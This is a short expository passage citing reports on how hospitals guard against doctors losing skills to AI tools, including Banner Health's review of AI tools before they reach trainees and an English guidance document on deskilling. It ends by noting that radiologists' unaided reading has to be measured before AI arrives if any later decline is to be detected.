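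Diaz (2026), in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma*, says that hospitals are introducing safeguards to preserve doctors' skills and independent judgement. Dyrda (2026), in *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine*, reports that Banner Health, an American hospital system, scrutinises every AI tool before it reaches trainees. In England, Health Education England's *The risk of deskilling* asks those leading AI adoption to ensure that local procedures exist to monitor and minimise that risk. A hospital can detect a decline in unaided reading only if it measured how well its radiologists read before the AI arrived.
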